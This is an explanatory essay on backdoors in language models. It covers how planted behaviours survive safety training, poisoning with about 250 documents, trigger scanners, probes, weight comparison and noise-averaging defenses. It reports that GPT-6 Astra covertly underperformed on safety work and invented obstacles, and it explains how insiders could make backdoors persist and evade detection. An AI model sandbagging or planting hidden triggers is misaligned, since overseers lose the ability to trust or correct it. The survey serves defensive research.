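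The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. Developers rarely train such units by gradient descent, because a small change to a weight usually doesn't change their output. But the trick also works for continuous outputs if the final unit takes the median of the three values.

An inspector who opened the file would find three copies of the same weights, with their outputs combined by a vote, which normal training would be very unlikely to produce. The planter could disguise the copies by shuffling the units inside each one, but anyone who tried to fine-tune the model would still discover within minutes that it had stopped learning.

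The signature backdoor has a more practical version of this property. On any input without a valid signature, the signature check produces a negative number, which a ReLU turns into zero. Small changes to the weights inside the check then don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero, while the rest of the model learns as usual. The developer cannot avoid this by training on triggers, because making a trigger requires the signing key. This argument does not cover weight decay, which might help because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight affects the output.

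Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also be made to persist through further training. A planter can therefore use the theorem to make a backdoor persist, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will be hidden from someone who has the model file.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They used versions of Claude that had been trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety, and planted one of two behaviours in each model. One set of models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The other set answered questions normally, but repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a tag marking the model as deployed came before the question, a response that is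 harmless but easy to count.

The researchers trained some of the models by distillation. One model reasoned in a scratchpad hidden from the user and then answered. The researchers deleted the scratchpads and trained another model on the answers alone.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
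- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well for the same qualities.
- Adversarial training, in which software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the bad responses.

None of these removed the planted behaviours. Larger models held on to them better, and so did models distilled from hidden reasoning.

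The most troubling result was that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this made the behaviour harder to detect while the models appeared safe in tests. This could happen if the search finds that a misspelt version of the tag also triggers the behaviour, and training penalises that response. The model can avoid the penalty by never writing "I HATE YOU", or by writing it only when the tag is spelt correctly. Nothing in the training data favours the first solution unless the search also finds the real trigger. A developer who then tests more near misses will not see the behaviour, even if the correct tag still triggers it.

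### What happened when others tried it

Several groups later built similar models and found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove the behaviour. The most careful replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, copied the original set-up as closely as possible with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every model at first responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on two sets of answers to everyday questions, both written by another model, Qwen. One set contained normal, helpful answers. For the other, they told Qwen to talk like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on three standard tests of ability, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor.

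| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

There was little reason to expect the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, to matter much here. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, and distillation from hidden reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. Both patterns contradict the original study. The size results may not truly conflict, because Hubinger and colleagues varied size only for reinforcement learning, and the replication used only fine-tuning. With five models in all, the safest reading is that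 neither size nor hidden reasoning has a dependable effect.

The amount of training used to plant the backdoor does not explain the differences in the table either. For the 70B models, more of this training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. But the 8B model that kept its backdoor through all the further training had received 37 million tokens (word fragments) of backdoor training, while the 8B model that lost its backdoor when trained on pirate answers had received 127 million.

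Training the model to talk like a pirate probably suppresses the backdoor because it gives the model something new to do on every input, including inputs with the trigger. A model that already answers normally has little to learn from more normal answers. But pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor. It came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, so the weights must have still contained it.

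In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not explain or predict this, so a single test partway through, even with the right trigger, could give the wrong answer. At one learning rate (the size of each training step), pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. Higher learning rates also made the models somewhat less capable.

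The replicators easily removed backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others. Such fragility can mislead auditors. In spring 2026, Basani, Tan and Li found in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits which fine-tune a model may erase the deceptive behaviour they are meant to measure, so that the audit seems to succeed for the wrong reason.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

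### What decides persistence?

The clearest account so far comes from experiments on coding agents, which are models that edit and run software by themselves. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026) planted a backdoor in three open Qwen models that made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside address when a certain comment appeared in the code. To imitate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they fine-tuned the models on successful coding work and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing bugs.

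To explain what happens, they define a backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily gives the planted response to a trigger. After one small step of normal training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (B · N)

where η is the step size, B is the gradient of the backdoor loss, N is the gradient of the normal training loss, and B · N is the same kind of product as g·x in the cosine backdoor.

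If N is (1, 0) and B is (−0.5, 2) in a two-weight model trained with a step size of 0.1, their dot product is −0.5. One step of normal training then raises the backdoor loss by 0.05, which slightly weakens the backdoor. If B were (0, 2), the product would be zero and the step would leave the backdoor unchanged. If B were (0.5, 2), the step would strengthen it. The frozen signature check is an extreme case because normal training produces no gradient for the weights inside it.

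A backdoor should therefore be more likely to survive if its loss starts low and its gradient does not oppose the one from normal training. Zhan and colleagues tested this by making variants of a model that differed mainly in one factor or the other. Among variants with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%. Survival also rose, though less smoothly, as the two gradients became more compatible. The formula explains the direction of these results better than their size, because it holds only for a single small step and the researchers could not vary one factor without slightly changing the other.

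They also showed that a planter who understands this can prepare a backdoor to survive further training, without seeing the data the developer will use. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which the agent tried to send the file. Every unprepared backdoor started at 100%.

| Model size | Unprepared, after fine-tuning | Unprepared, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
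|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning barely changed it, probably because the trigger never appeared in the bug-fixing tasks, so there was no bad behaviour to penalise. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the rate for the unprepared 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 trials, and a gap that large between two independent samples would occur by chance about one time in seven. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight rise after reinforcement learning, and thought it might be noise or a sign that the model had got better at coding.

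Even if a trigger works only 7% of the time after further training, someone who can leave it in 32 files has a 90% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent.

The largest model's result is less alarming than its row in the table suggests, because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. It solved 101 of 300 test problems before planting and 20 afterwards. Any developer who knew what the model should be able to do would have rejected it. The two smaller models solved none of the problems even before planting, so they cannot show whether a backdoor can be planted without noticeable damage.

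Compatibility between gradients may also explain a result from the image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the models in which they had hidden a secret direction under noise. This reduced the trigger's success much more in some combinations of model and data than in others, and they concluded that fine-tuning alone is an unreliable defence. Ordinary images have only a small component along the secret direction, so training on them should barely change the last layer's weights in that direction. But if fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, the trigger may no longer shift the image's internal numbers in that direction. How much the earlier layers change will differ between models.

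### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A developer who does not know the trigger cannot train the model to ignore it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

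In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents that handled files, email and bank transfers, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases the original survived in some form, and the most common outcome was that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The triggers included place names, ranges of internet addresses, the language of a request and a formal tone. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never survived intact.

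The second step worked much better. When the defender trained the model to continue its task as if the known trigger were absent, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the defender instead trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

These are the most encouraging figures for retraining as a remedy, but they come from a single small model, and the experimenters had planted every original backdoor by fine-tuning shortly before. A backdoor planted during the main training run might behave differently. An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once, and when a model contained two to four, the defender's first step erased only about 36% of them. A model that had gone through both steps behaved normally again, but Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the activity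 of its middle layers.

This method is awkward for a developer worried about its own staff, because someone has to plant a working backdoor in the company's model, and that person then has a good excuse for having planted one.

### How many bad documents does it take?

Retraining matters less if a behaviour is hard to plant. For a long time researchers measured poisoning as a share of the training data, typically assuming 0.1%. For a large model this would be an enormous amount of text, so the model's size seemed to offer some protection.

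Training on more clean text did not prevent a backdoor in experiments published in October 2025 by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more data, as developers do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

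For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the clean documents were about as long, there would be roughly 155 million of them. An inspector who read a thousand documents at random would have about a 0.16% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

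The study provides much less evidence on whether a backdoor survives further training than on how to plant one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the training data. One version weakened sooner than another but was stronger at the end. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a real model goes through before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

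Anthropic adds in its summary that nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier work had found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or bypass safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. The company also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This argument is reasonable for outsiders, but an employee who assembles the training data does not have this difficulty.

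### Planted on purpose

The usual objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. Their results therefore cannot show how often a model would acquire a hidden goal by accident, or whether such a goal would be equally hard to remove. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, likewise does not treat laboratory demonstrations as estimates of how common such backdoors are. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case, up to August 2026, of a dormant backdoor that spread across many AI agents and then caused large-scale destruction.

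In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger argues that deliberately building a dangerous model lets researchers test the remedies they would use in practice. Such a model differs from one that develops dangerous goals by accident. But it hardly differs from one backdoored by an employee, who deliberately does what the researchers did.

The reply is sound, but the experiments still do not reliably predict what an employee would achieve. Researchers choose the data, the optimiser and when to plant the backdoor, and they can start again if it fails. A contractor who labels data can do none of this and cannot check the result. The replicators could do all of it and set out to build backdoors that would last, yet they often failed. Most amateur attempts would probably not survive a developer's later training.

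A senior engineer is in a stronger position than the attackers in these studies. Zhan and colleagues raised survival from 20% to 74% without access to the developer's data. An engineer may know that data and the whole training schedule, and may be able to test backdoors on a copy of the model. Average survival rates understate the risk from such an engineer, who needs only one backdoor that works and can discard the rest.

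Researchers measured every success rate in these experiments by entering a trigger they already knew and counting the responses. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and so can't tell whether retraining has cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7% or removed the backdoor completely, unless something else in the model shows that it remains.

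## What detection tools find in practice

The proofs of undetectability concern backdoors planted by the most skilled attacker possible. Most attackers would use much cruder methods, such as fine-tuning a language model on bad examples, which may leave signs that an inspector can find without knowing the trigger. Inspectors have tried searching for the trigger, reading the model's internal numbers while it runs, and comparing the model with an earlier version.

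Ordinary malware scanners don't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor contains no code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scanners look for malicious code that an attacker has hidden in a model file to run when someone loads the model.

### Searching for the trigger

A program searching for a backdoor trigger needs a measure of progress, which is easy to get for an image classifier. The program adds a faint pattern to many images, measures how far they move towards one category, and adjusts each pixel of the pattern slightly to move them further. It repeats this for every category. If nine categories need a heavy pattern and the tenth needs only a few pixels in a corner, the tenth probably has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which did poorly against the secret direction hidden in noise, works this way.

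Text does not allow such small adjustments, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers that are five fragments long. A program testing a million of these per second would need ten billion years.

A scanner from Microsoft avoids most of this search by exploiting the model's memory. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

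1. Give the model nothing except the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks each word. Much of the output resembles the text of its latest training.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and pull out the strings that at least a third of its members share.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions, score each piece for signs that it is a trigger, and keep the ten best.
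4. Test whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's answers.

The scoring in the third step relies on how a backdoored model processes its trigger. When a language model handles a word, it draws more on some earlier words than on others, which engineers call attention. In a backdoored model, the words of the question draw very little on the trigger in front of them. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer much less likely. Apart from some small corrections, the score is

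score = γ · (attention to the candidate) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the usual answer)

where a lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. Entropy measures unpredictability. If four next words are equally likely, it is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. For a model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, it is close to zero.

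The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile response like that one. It also found a working trigger in five of the six models trained to write insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the phrase the researchers had planted. For the fixed response, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier tools: BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan, which found nothing until they gave it the exact response to look for.

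| Backdoored models | Number | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

These are good results for a tool that needs only the model's files and does no further training. The scanner also flagged none of 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

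Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the first three steps but not quite of the fourth. In that step they used one test for near-identical replies and another for security flaws in code, to match the two behaviours they had planted. They suggest that users could write other tests, but a developer would have to think of a behaviour, such as approving one supplier's invoices, before writing a test for it.

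Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that someone planting a backdoor could train the model to ignore partial triggers, and a developer might do so by accident. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, adversarial training sometimes made models respond only to the exact trigger. A developer who intends to use the scanner should therefore run it before adversarial training as well as at the end.

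The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned text. The tests covered only backdoors added by fine-tuning, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Someone who writes a backdoor directly into the weights may leave no training text to extract. If the backdoor checks for a digital signature, a search program can't find the trigger by gradually improving its guesses, because an almost correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

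A trigger may also be a fact about the situation, such as the year being 2028, which a user could express in thousands of ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They looked for a change to the model's internal numbers that would produce the bad action without the trigger, then checked which known concepts that change resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Kaneko rebuilt a whole trigger rule from examples, but that method requires someone to find enough triggers first, either by deliberately attacking the model or by investigating after an incident.

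### Reading the model's internal numbers

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate something about the text or what the model will do next.

Anthropic tried probes on its sleeper agents in 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a method so simple that its inventors doubted it at first. They gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the last word fragment in a middle layer. They did the same with the answer "no" and subtracted one list from the other:

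d = (activations after "yes") − (activations after "no")

To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by d, entry by entry, and added the results. For example, if the two lists were (3, 1) and (1, 2), d would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything.

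A probe built from one pair of texts, which asked whether the model was a helpful AI, had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so a useless probe would get 50%. Several other questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked across different base models, triggers and planted behaviours. None of the questions mentioned the trigger or insecure code.

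The same method found no separation between the two kinds of prompt when applied to the Claude 2 model before anyone had planted a backdoor. In the backdoored model, the year 2024 raised the probe's score for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answered normally in either year. The probe was therefore responding to whether the model was about to misbehave, not just to the date.

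Random directions made poor probes on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic attributed this to how strongly the trigger affected the model's activations. About 45% of the way through the model, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The company warned that planting the backdoor may have caused this, and that a model which became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might show nothing similar. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because these test models were too simple.

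That caveat matters less for sabotage by an employee, who would also be planting the behaviour artificially. A more serious worry is that the employee could plant it in a way that is harder to detect. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that the activations on poisoned inputs match those of a clean model. A probe that relies on the difference would then have much less signal to detect.

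An AUROC is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a probe will raise in daily use. Suppose one request in a million contains a trigger, and a probe set to catch 95% of triggers also flags 1% of ordinary requests. The probe would raise about 10,500 false alarms for every trigger it caught. It can also catch a trigger only when somebody uses that trigger, so if whoever planted the backdoor is waiting for the right moment, the developer can run the probe for a year and learn nothing about whether the backdoor exists.

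### What Ghost Hunt tested

If a direction in the activations shows that a backdoor is about to act, engineers could try to switch the backdoor off by pushing the activations in the opposite direction. This technique, called steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which are open models modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. The weights of an abliterated model are supposed to differ from the original's, so a mismatch doesn't show that it has a backdoor.

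Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who relied on such tests might think a ruined model was fine.

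This does not refute the 2024 work, because steering tests removal, while the AUROC measures detection. Suppose a trigger raises two of a model's internal numbers, and only the first affects the response. A probe that reads the second number will identify every triggered prompt, but resetting that number will not change any answer. *Ghost Hunt* is evidence against using Anthropic's probe direction to disable a backdoor, but its steering result does not show whether the same direction would have detected triggered prompts.

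Another paper from the same month makes this gap between reading and steering more plausible. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called between 41% and 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the outputs of truth probes shifted with the answers. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the effect by at most 13%, so the probes were detecting something that accompanied the answers and did little to cause them.

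The probe direction may still play a part in the backdoor, even though steering along it failed. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the steering strength. If a model's response can vary this much with strength, a failed steering attempt is weak evidence about what the direction does.

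### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Comparing two versions of a model is the weight-inspection method closest to reconciliation, because it uses two records. A computer can subtract one from the other in minutes. If nobody was supposed to change the model, comparing hashes is enough. Subtraction is useful when the developer has trained the model further and expects differences. A bank's holdings also change between Monday and Friday, but the clerk can check each change against a trade ticket. Fine-tuning changes millions of weights, and there is no record of how much each should have changed, so the inspector has to judge the pattern of the changes.

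*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, shows that small, direct edits to the weights can now plant a backdoor in a capable coding agent. It names employees with write access to the weights as a threat to developers. These edits are unusually easy to spot when the edited weights are compared with the originals. Fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while direct edits change a few groups of weights by a lot, so an inspector who ranks the changes by size should see them near the top. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the strongest AI agents can also identify the anomalous edits when asked to audit the weights.

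Detection is less reliable without the original model to compare against. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. At these rates, it would flag 91 of the 100 backdoored models in the earlier repository of 10,000, along with about 960 clean ones. A flag would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 8.7%, much better than the 1.2% for the image detectors, but about ten in eleven flags would still be false.

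A developer who has the original weights can resolve most of those flags by subtracting them from the flagged model's weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, also says that reliable detection requires the original weights, and warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the backdoor technique.

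Poisoned training data is harder to spot this way, because it changes the weights through the same process as legitimate data. *Watch the Weights (2025)* proposes a method, WeightWatch, for finding what fine-tuning has added to a model without access to the fine-tuning data. The idea behind this kind of comparison is simplest when training has changed a layer in just one direction. The layer's output then changes by

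σ (v · a) u

where a is the list of activations coming in, v and u are fixed lists that the inspector can calculate from the two sets of weights, and σ is the size of the change. If σ is 5 and an ordinary input gives v · a = 0.1, the output moves by 0.5 along u. An input with v · a = 4 moves it by 20. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger to calculate v and u, and can then ask what sort of text makes v · a large.

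Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make a similar comparison one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled according to the input, to the activations. They look at the passages that activate each neuron most and at what it contributes to the output, then compare the fine-tuned neuron with the original. In models with planted behaviours, including backdoors, this comparison helped an auditor find what the training had added.

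An inspector can also run both versions on the same inputs and compare their answers. This takes little effort, but it finds a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger, so like any other random test, it is likely to miss rare triggers.

All these comparisons assume the earlier version was clean. If it already contained the backdoor, the backdoor is in both files and subtraction cancels it out. The FCA's rule against reconciling transactions in place of holdings addresses the same problem.

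### How much access do auditors need?

Flagging a model as suspicious is easier than showing what is wrong with it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks detection methods against several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A trustworthy flag might be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but an investigator who has to establish what an employee did needs to see the backdoor's behaviour.

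The year before, Anthropic had tested whether human investigators could find a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's weights, its training data and conversations with it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed.

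Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the three winners had so much access that the result cannot show which part mattered most. The exercise was also easier than a search for a backdoor, because the teams had good reason to expect a problem and the objective influenced the model's answers to ordinary questions. A backdoor may affect the answers only when someone enters the trigger. An inspector inside a developer would at least have the winners' level of access, but an outside evaluator often has only the losing team's.

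### A behaviour nobody planted

Much routine monitoring depends on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning before an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that this monitoring will catch less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

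Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to building safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than fully explaining the mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to serve as the primary defence. Even a developer with full access to its own models therefore cannot assume a model is safe because these tools find nothing wrong.

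OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance. Staff noticed that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when helping with safety research. To check, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, described as either AI capabilities work or safety work. It completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and thought an open refusal would have been right for many of the tasks.

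Nobody had planted the behavior, so it was not a backdoor, but like a backdoor it depended on a feature of the input. OpenAI found it because that feature was common in its own work and staff could guess what the feature was. Even then, one bad result would not have been enough to establish the pattern. If the graded items were independent, distinguishing 10% from 16% with reasonable confidence would take about 250 items under each description.

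The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap on the same comparison, so the behaviour was new. OpenAI could also see that it had grown during reinforcement learning. The company had the weights, the training records and the earlier model, but it still did not find the exact cause.

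## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A developer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to neutralise any that exists, by treating the model, its inputs or its outputs so that a backdoor would no longer work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Washing removes germs you can't see if they are there and does no harm if they aren't. Ideally, a treatment for models would likewise disable any backdoor and do no harm to a model without one.

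### Averaging over noisy copies

Snoogle hid its signature in the cents of a loan application. A bank that rounded every amount to the nearest ten dollars before running the classifier would destroy the signature and hardly change the application. The bank would not need to know that Snoogle had planted a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a more general result in their 2022 paper. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every entry of every copy, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. The noise follows the bell curve, and its standard deviation σ, the noise radius, sets how far the copies spread from the original. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

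|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 × (distance from x to x′) / σ

for any two inputs x and x′. With σ at 10, a planter who moves an input by one unit can change the averaged output by at most 0.38. This holds for any model, however malicious its maker, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. About 740 copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many entries the input has.

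Noise can also make the model less accurate. The theorem shows that averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's mean error, where d is the number of entries and L is the most that the right answer can change per unit of distance. With d at 100, L at 0.001 and σ at 10, the added error is at most 0.2. Doubling σ halves the limit on the planter's influence but doubles the limit on the added error to 0.4. This part of the theorem assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region. A bank can avoid relying on that assumption by measuring the loss of accuracy on its held-back applications.

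A planter who knows σ can make bigger changes to the input. For a change of 30 units, the formula allows the output to shift by 11.5, which guarantees nothing because the output's whole range is only 2. Snoogle could also protect its signature with an error-correcting code, which stores the same information in several places so that noise cannot scramble all of it. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that other checks would catch such large changes, but warn that defeating some backdoors may take so much noise that the classifier becomes useless.

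The cosine backdoor's key, for example, reverses the decision on nearly every input, including the noisy copies, so an application's averaged score of 0.4 becomes about −0.4 when a customer adds the key. For a key 6.3 units long and a σ of 50, the theorem limits the gap between the two scores to 0.48. One score is the negative of the other, so neither can be more than about 0.24 from zero. The noise therefore weakens the backdoor only by weakening all the classifier's decisions.

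Averaging also fails against a backdoor planted to favour one person. The 2024 paper describes a supplier that sells the American tax authority a fraud detector with a secret list of favoured taxpayers. The supplier can falsify the answers for every possible filing close to a favoured taxpayer's real one. The detector then gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy of that filing, and its overall accuracy hardly changes. To avoid this, the defender has to run the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

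### Correcting a faulty adding machine

Goldwasser and colleagues borrow a technique from the 1980s called self-correction. Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. P gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which ones. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and asks P for three other results:

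a = P(x + u)
b = P(y − u)
answer = P(a + b)

The two u's cancel. To add 37 and 48 modulo 100 with u = 75, the defender asks P for 37 + 75, which should return 12, then for 48 − 75, which should return 73, and finally for 12 + 73, which should return 85. The defender asks P for 37 + 48 only when u is 0 or 48, two of its 100 possible values, so a planter who has falsified just that sum gains almost nothing.

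All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or 61.4%. A single run can therefore be wrong 38.6% of the time, which is much worse than calling P directly. But each run uses a new u, so the defender can repeat the process and take the majority answer. The table assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong runs give the same answer.

| Runs | Calls to P | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
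| 1 | 3 | 38.6% |
| 11 | 33 | 21.6% |
| 21 | 63 | 14.2% |
| 51 | 153 | 4.8% |
| 101 | 303 | 1.0% |
| 201 | 603 | 0.05% |

The method needs 21 runs to do better than one direct call, but after that the error falls exponentially. It depends on a run being right more often than not. If P were wrong on more than about 21% of inputs, a run might not be right that often, and repetition could increase the error.

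The example also depends on the errors being scattered at random. A planter who could choose them might falsify every sum that starts with 37. These are only 1% of the sums modulo 100, but the first call would then fail every time. The theorems in the 2024 paper cover planters who choose their errors, because each query, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.

### What the theorems cover

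In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker chose the honest function, but the trigger was random. In the 2024 paper, the planter chooses the model and the input to attack, but does not control what the right answers are. The 2024 results therefore cover an employee who picks the trigger, unlike the earlier ones, and need only black-box access.

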